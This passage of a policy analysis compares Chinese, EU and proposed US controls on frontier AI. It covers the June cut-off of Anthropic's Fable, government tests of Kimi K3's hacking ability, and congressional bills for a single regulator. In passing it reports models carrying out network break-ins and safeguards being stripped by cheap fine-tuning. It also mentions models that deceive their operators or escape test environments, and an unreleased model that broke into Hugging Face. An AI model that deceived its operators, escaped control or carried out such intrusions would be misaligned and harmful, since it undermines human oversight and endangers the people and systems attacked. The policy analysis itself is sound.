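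Another purchase like Meta's might start two of these reviews, one by the Commerce Ministry and one by the state planner, because the October registration rule applies when a foreigner gains ownership or control of a listed Chinese technology. But no known rule makes a failed security assessment grounds for refusing an export licence, or lets an approved filing count in a company's favour when it applies for one.

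On the public record, China runs most of its controls separately. Security review and public release are linked domestically, and export control would gain limited power over open releases if the draft became final. The ministry's explanation does not address foreigners renting computers in China. But the authorities may work together more closely than the record shows. All three answer to the same party leadership, which can settle a case in private, and the July talks became known only because three people spoke to a reporter.

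### The European Union's two laws

In the European Union, the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office authority over general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a risk across the Union, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can require access to the model, and RUSI points out that it can appoint independent experts to test it. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and a developer that refuses faces a fine.

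European law therefore also links the examination of a model to its release, but the examination mostly happens after launch, since a developer doesn't need the office's approval to start selling. The criteria are public. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a tenth of the American threshold. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this covers the original developer more easily than someone who later removes the safeguards, because removing them takes almost no computing power.

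RUSI considers the EU's published legal basis the main difference from the American review, whose threshold is classified. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Laboratories also hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is their regulator.

A separate law, the dual-use regulation of 2021, governs export control. The Union keeps a common list of controlled items, but national authorities decide most licence applications. A member state can also control unlisted items to protect public security, and the treaties leave national security to each member state.

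If a company in Paris trains a closed model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office can examine it and the Commission can restrict its sale in all twenty-seven EU countries. If the company wants to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, any licence would come from French officials, who would apply different criteria. They might well read the AI Office's findings, but these would not determine the outcome. A company in Munich with a similar model would apply to German officials, who might reach a different answer.

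This division makes it hard for any one European official to do what Lutnick did in June. It also leaves European customers exposed to US decisions, because the Commission can remove an American model from the European market but cannot make the US government supply one.

### Allies after the June cut-off

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Leaders could have raised the matter with both Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. CEPA, a Washington think-tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that the United States had shown it could use AI access as a tool of foreign policy, with immediate effect everywhere and no real recourse. British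 customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain, by CEPA's account, had reviewed the model before the launch, as the United States had.

Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, drew the fullest argument from this episode. They write that advanced models are becoming useful for defending national computer networks, but that a foreign government can withdraw them within days. Attackers are less affected, they argue, because they can misuse ordinary commercial accounts or run open models. An ally may therefore lose its best defensive tools while its enemies keep nearly equivalent ones.

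Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country can build a national substitute. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs between $3 billion and $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. They cite an estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, if a frontier run costs $100 million, one three years later would cost about $4.3 billion.

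The price of entry may be somewhat lower than outsiders think. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high. But a newcomer would also need researchers and experience that it cannot simply buy.

National programmes have not ended the dependence so far. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and publishes its own open models, but it relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. The European Union planned four or five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, and Xinhua reported in November that the number had grown to seven. These will also run on imported chips. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", though Woodward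 and Rogoyski note that the government's plans do not claim parity with the leaders.

As a cheaper course, they recommend that a government run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for its most sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and negotiate with Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They compare frontier AI to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo because it did not fully trust American assurances about GPS. But a navigation satellite stays useful for years, while a frontier model may fall behind within months, so Europe would have to keep rebuilding an AI equivalent of Galileo.

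The June cutoff may also prove to be an exception. Access returned after eighteen days, and Commerce is not known to have sent another such letter. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. A single case proves that access can be revoked but gives little evidence of how often that will happen.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American government testing centres, the AI Security Institute and CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise.

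In one test, ExploitBench, the model had to build a working attack from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most severe result is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, like the one the British institute had given Mythos Preview.

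| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent; the previous best open model scored 24 | Well ahead |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 flaws | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The closed models ran with some of their safeguards switched off, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's overall score is also imprecise because it comes from one set of 41 tasks.

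The single break-in in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. It still shows that an open model can complete such an attack, a little over three months after the British institute reported that the closed Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so. The gap between open and closed models was much wider on harder tasks, where the open model failed to achieve code execution. These results are from July, and closed models have improved since. By September, OpenAI's Astra had built a complete attack on a well-protected browser.

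The assessment came four days before the deadline for publishing the weights, but neither testing centre could have made Moonshot delay publication. This inability is the clearest limit on a merged control. An export order works by threatening a company that holds the only copy of a model, and a review before release works if the company values its relations with the reviewers. Once a company outside American jurisdiction has published its weights, American officials cannot order anyone to switch the model off.

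Governments still have some influence over the hardware that runs AI models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most users will rent them or pay a company that hosts the model. A July letter from the Little Tech Association, an American group of start-ups, pointed out that these hosts can verify customers, keep logs and limit heavy use. Cloud access rules could therefore reach people whom export control on models cannot. However, the American rule of November 2026 is not designed to do this. A set of 64 Nvidia H100s would have about one-twelfth of the computing power at which the rule begins to apply.

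### Could governments restrict open weights next?

Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. The Little Tech Association, writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked officials to regulate dangerous capabilities, users and deployments instead of publication. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories make, sell or depend on open models or the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

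In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects restrictions on open models to arrive without a formal ban. Officials could exclude the models from government contracts, quietly press the large cloud companies that host them, and keep warning about the risks until businesses stay away. Their case is easier to make because the leading open models are Chinese, so officials can call them both dangerous and the product of theft. The deeper difficulty, according to Leicht, is that the government accepted Fable's return because of its filters, and nobody can impose filters on a model whose weights are public. The report that the White House was considering extending its framework to open models is consistent with Leicht's forecast but doesn't confirm it.

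Gomes argues that restricting open models may move the danger instead of reducing it. Users who lose a legal source may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor them. His evidence is mostly about people evading other restrictions, such as a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and employees who use AI tools their companies have banned. This shows that people evade controls, but not that limiting open weights would make the world less safe overall. His point that closed models can also lose their safeguards is better supported. In a 2024 experiment, researchers removed the safeguards from an older OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples through the company's service, for less than twenty cents.

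China could also impose restrictions. Its Commerce Ministry discussed limits on open models in July but proposed automatic licences for them in October, which suggests that it values their spread abroad, at least for now. A country that relies on Chinese open models as insurance against US restrictions therefore depends on Chinese licensing policy, and possibly on US rules about who may host the models.

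Neither government can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough chips to run them, and practise switching from the closed models they normally use. These preparations would have kept a British agency working through the eighteen days in June. In a longer cut-off, its stored model would fall further behind, and the agency would need somebody, most likely a Chinese company, to publish a better one.

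## Late 2026: bills for a single regulator

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and Anthropic had been circulating a fourth text of its own. None is law, but all four would replace the summer's improvised controls with a statute administered mainly by the Commerce Department, which already houses the export licensing office, BIS, and the testing centre, CAISI.

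*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who tests the models and whether a company needs permission before releasing one.

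The bills' sponsors have almost no time left. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control. That includes the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has already approved. The executive branch is moving faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

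### Four designs

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the four, grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have had private verification organisations monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The bill that followed on 23 July kept independent audits and varied developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

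The most disputed part of the June draft was its displacement of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought it would do net harm because it displaced so many of those laws. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. It also sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan is still talking to him.

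Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That slightly overstates current practice, since officials are known to have held back only GPT-5.6. The bill would make it illegal to release an advanced model without approval, whereas companies that do so now take a chance on how officials react.

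The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. That is earlier than a review before public release, which matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

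The draft would almost immediately give the secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, officials could stop a model that spring, while most of the system for judging models would not apply until September 2028. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, models' cyber abilities would double almost four times in those 18 months. During that time the secretary could stop models without settled criteria, roughly as Lutnick could in June, although this time Congress would have granted the power openly. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and promises due process.

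Anthropic's draft bill, a confidential text that Politico published on 16 October, would limit the government's power to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order.

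The table draws on Transformer's comparison and Jacobs's release for the three congressional bills, and on press accounts of the leaked text for Anthropic's bill. A dash marks a point those accounts don't cover.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | On what standard | Appeal or court review | Export and cloud powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The government | No binding federal safety standards | – | No transfer from BIS described |
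| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | – | – | No transfer from BIS described |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Government safety standards; serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Due process promised, no route given | No transfer from BIS described |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the laboratory may pay | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above the harm thresholds | A judge decides before any block | No transfer from BIS described; other agencies may not suspend a model |

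The last column matters because a bill that does not move BIS's powers adds a regulator next to BIS and does not replace it.

The three proposals would treat Heron, the invented Seattle model, very differently if testers found that it could break into the networks of well-defended banks. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait, and Heron would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators might find the problem before the company's own engineers started using Heron, and the secretary could then stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would make the finding, and any action would be left to the government.

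Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce of an imminent risk. Commerce would then have to build a case separate from the evaluator's. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that a judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The company could sell Heron until the judge ruled. In June, by comparison, Fable went offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter.

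On the public evidence, the bypass Amazon found in Fable would probably have failed Anthropic's test. Whether that counts for or against the draft depends on whether one thinks the June order was a mistake.

### One department, two rulebooks

Putting the new regulator in Commerce would give it the same political chief as BIS, but so far sharing a department has not meant making decisions together. Commerce's licensing, cloud and testing staff worked under separate authorities in 2024, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule written outside the department, by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

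The commerce secretary is a more likely link between these controls than the department as a whole. Lutnick signed the June order and withdrew it after officials had tested new safeguards. Under the SAFE AI draft, a commerce secretary could block a model's release under one statute while overseeing export licences under another. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft would also have let the secretary appoint CAISI's director. The same official would then have overseen the testers and the licensing office and, depending on the bill, could also have blocked a release.

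Release and export would still be separate decisions in law. Blocking Heron's release on safety grounds would also keep it from foreign customers, which would settle much of the export question. But even if Heron passed every test and was approved for release, the company could still need a licence before sending its weights to Brazil. Defense, Energy and State would also keep their say over export licences, though nothing described gives them a vote on a model's release.

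A full merger would need a clause linking the decisions, such as one making a failed evaluation grounds for refusing an export licence. Transformer's comparison describes no such clause. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would merge security review with public release but leave export control and cloud access to BIS.

Congress could increase the overlap by passing the Remote Access Security Act along with one of these bills. Two parts of Commerce might then regulate the same API, one because of what the model can do and the other because of who is using it.

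The two parts might also give companies different rights, because the export statute exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary court review. A secretary who wanted to stop a model could choose between an order that courts could readily review and an is-informed letter that they mostly could not. Unless Congress removed the second option, an official who wanted to act quickly would have a reason to avoid the new procedure.

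Anthropic, which had lost two models to such a letter, tried to close this gap. Its draft bill puts the Commerce Department in charge. It bars any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's article. Those words might not have stopped Lutnick, because he runs Commerce and his letter required a licence for foreign users without formally suspending anything. To prevent a repeat, a bill would probably have to mention export licences by name.

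Hashim objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Both complaints concern the same provision. There are doubts about June's export order, but it relied on the only American power that has so far been used to take a frontier model off the market against its developer's wishes. Congress would be unwise to remove that power without replacing it with one that works as fast.

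### What joining the functions would gain

A single regulator could deal with risks that now fall between the responsibilities of separate offices. A Shanghai laboratory that cannot easily rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia may be able to pay to use an American model running on similar chips. No one is currently required to explain this difference in treatment, though there may be good reasons for it.

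A single regulator would also have one set of facts. If it both ran the tests and chose the remedy, it would find it harder to give several different reasons for one order, as officials did in June.

The best argument for combining the functions is that a single regulator could use milder measures. In June BIS had no clear power to order a better filter or a limit on particular kinds of request. A regulator with direct authority over releases could have left Fable available for most purposes while Anthropic fixed the weak point.

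None of this strictly requires a merger. Congress could order CAISI to send its results to BIS and the NSA within a fixed time, so that the agencies share the same facts but still decide separately. But coordination cannot give an agency a remedy that its own statute does not provide.

### The objections, and how a statute might meet them

A single regulator would give a president one place to apply pressure. This risk is more than theoretical, since Judge Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic was unlawful. If the same office could block a company's releases, restrict its exports and cut off its foreign cloud customers, a company that quarreled with the White House might lose all three at once.

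But dividing the powers did not protect Anthropic in June, when officials from several agencies acted together. A statute could make abuse easier to detect by requiring published criteria and written reasons, so that a court could compare the regulator's treatment of two companies with similar models. Those rules would help only after the abuse had occurred, and a regulator in Commerce would still be under a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

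Secrecy is harder to deal with. Safety testing can be fairly open, while export licensing and intelligence work are mostly closed, and a body that did both might treat everything as sensitive. Congress could move partway towards the old encryption rules, which De Mooy uses as a model, by making the regulator publish its thresholds and the results of its decisions and keep only the test questions classified. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations went further, asking for evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent".

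The drafts take extreme positions on appeal rights. Anthropic's would require a judge to rule before any block, which protects the developer but could leave a dangerous model on sale for weeks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, complained that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. His criticism of the wording is fair, although a judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass casualties would hardly overlook that harm. Under a purely administrative block, by contrast, the developer may lose months of sales before any court hears its case.

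The safeguards that the Bernstein panel wanted for encryption licences suggest a compromise. A statute could let the secretary stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after, say, fourteen days unless a judge extended it. The government could act as quickly as it did in June, and the company would know when the order had to end.

Approval systems also tend to suit large companies, which can more easily pay the staff needed and wait for a decision. FRONTIER's July version tried to avoid this by setting duties according to a developer's size. That spares start-ups the cost of an audit, but the biggest laboratories can still shape the rules that smaller firms will face as they grow. Published standards would reduce that advantage, and a deadline for decisions would help smaller firms most, because they are less able to pay engineers while a finished model awaits approval.

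Another problem is expertise. Export officials are used to asking who will receive an item and what they will do with it, but a model that deceives its operators or escapes a test environment is dangerous whoever the customer is, and its first victims may well be American. Conversely, someone can be good at testing models and know little about Chinese procurement networks. The sensible solution is to have CAISI determine what a model can do and require BIS to accept that finding, while BIS continues to judge recipients and destinations.

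Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would instead put the testers in the Energy Department. It would make developers above a threshold of computing power submit models to a testing programme there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would separate the testers from BIS more clearly than any plan based in Commerce, although Energy already reviews export licence applications and could use its test findings in those reviews.

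Any of these designs could fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to test. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensed private verifiers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and the methods will have to be developed quickly. The SAFE AI draft favors government testing, while the other two bills favor private verifiers. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, and Senator Maria Cantwell has pressed for a larger government role in testing.

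### Graded remedies and an industry-funded body

Some proposals do not require choosing between one powerful regulator and the present arrangement. Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, favours graded remedies, which would give officials steps to take before withdrawing a model. These remedies could work with one agency or several, because they mainly concern what officials do after a finding, rather than which agency makes it.

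Under a ladder of this kind, the first step for Fable might have been a deadline for repairing the filter. If Anthropic had missed it, officials could have suspended the model's security functions for customers whose identity the company had not checked, and ordered a complete withdrawal only if nothing milder would contain the danger. Each step would need its own published trigger, or officials could go straight to withdrawal whenever they were alarmed. Graded remedies also work much better for closed models, because a company that has published its weights can no longer carry out most of these steps.

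Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. This would partly solve the staffing problem, since the laboratories can pay for researchers and computing power that a government office may struggle to afford. It might also keep technical standards steadier when administrations change.

The difficulty is keeping evaluation independent of the laboratories. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and would let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators on those terms to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. A common fund would remove part of that incentive, because no laboratory could switch to a more lenient evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)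 similarly suggests an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. But a handful of large companies would still supply most of the money for an industry-funded body, and they share interests, such as having standards that only they can easily meet.

Such a body could decide how to measure a model's hacking ability, and a government agency could then decide what to do about the result. The body itself should not have the power to ban a rival's product or decide which foreign customers may rent chips. Hassabis's proposal therefore suits an arrangement in which several authorities share one set of tests but keep their separate powers. For that to work, Congress would have to require the government to use the body's tests, since officials now choose their own.
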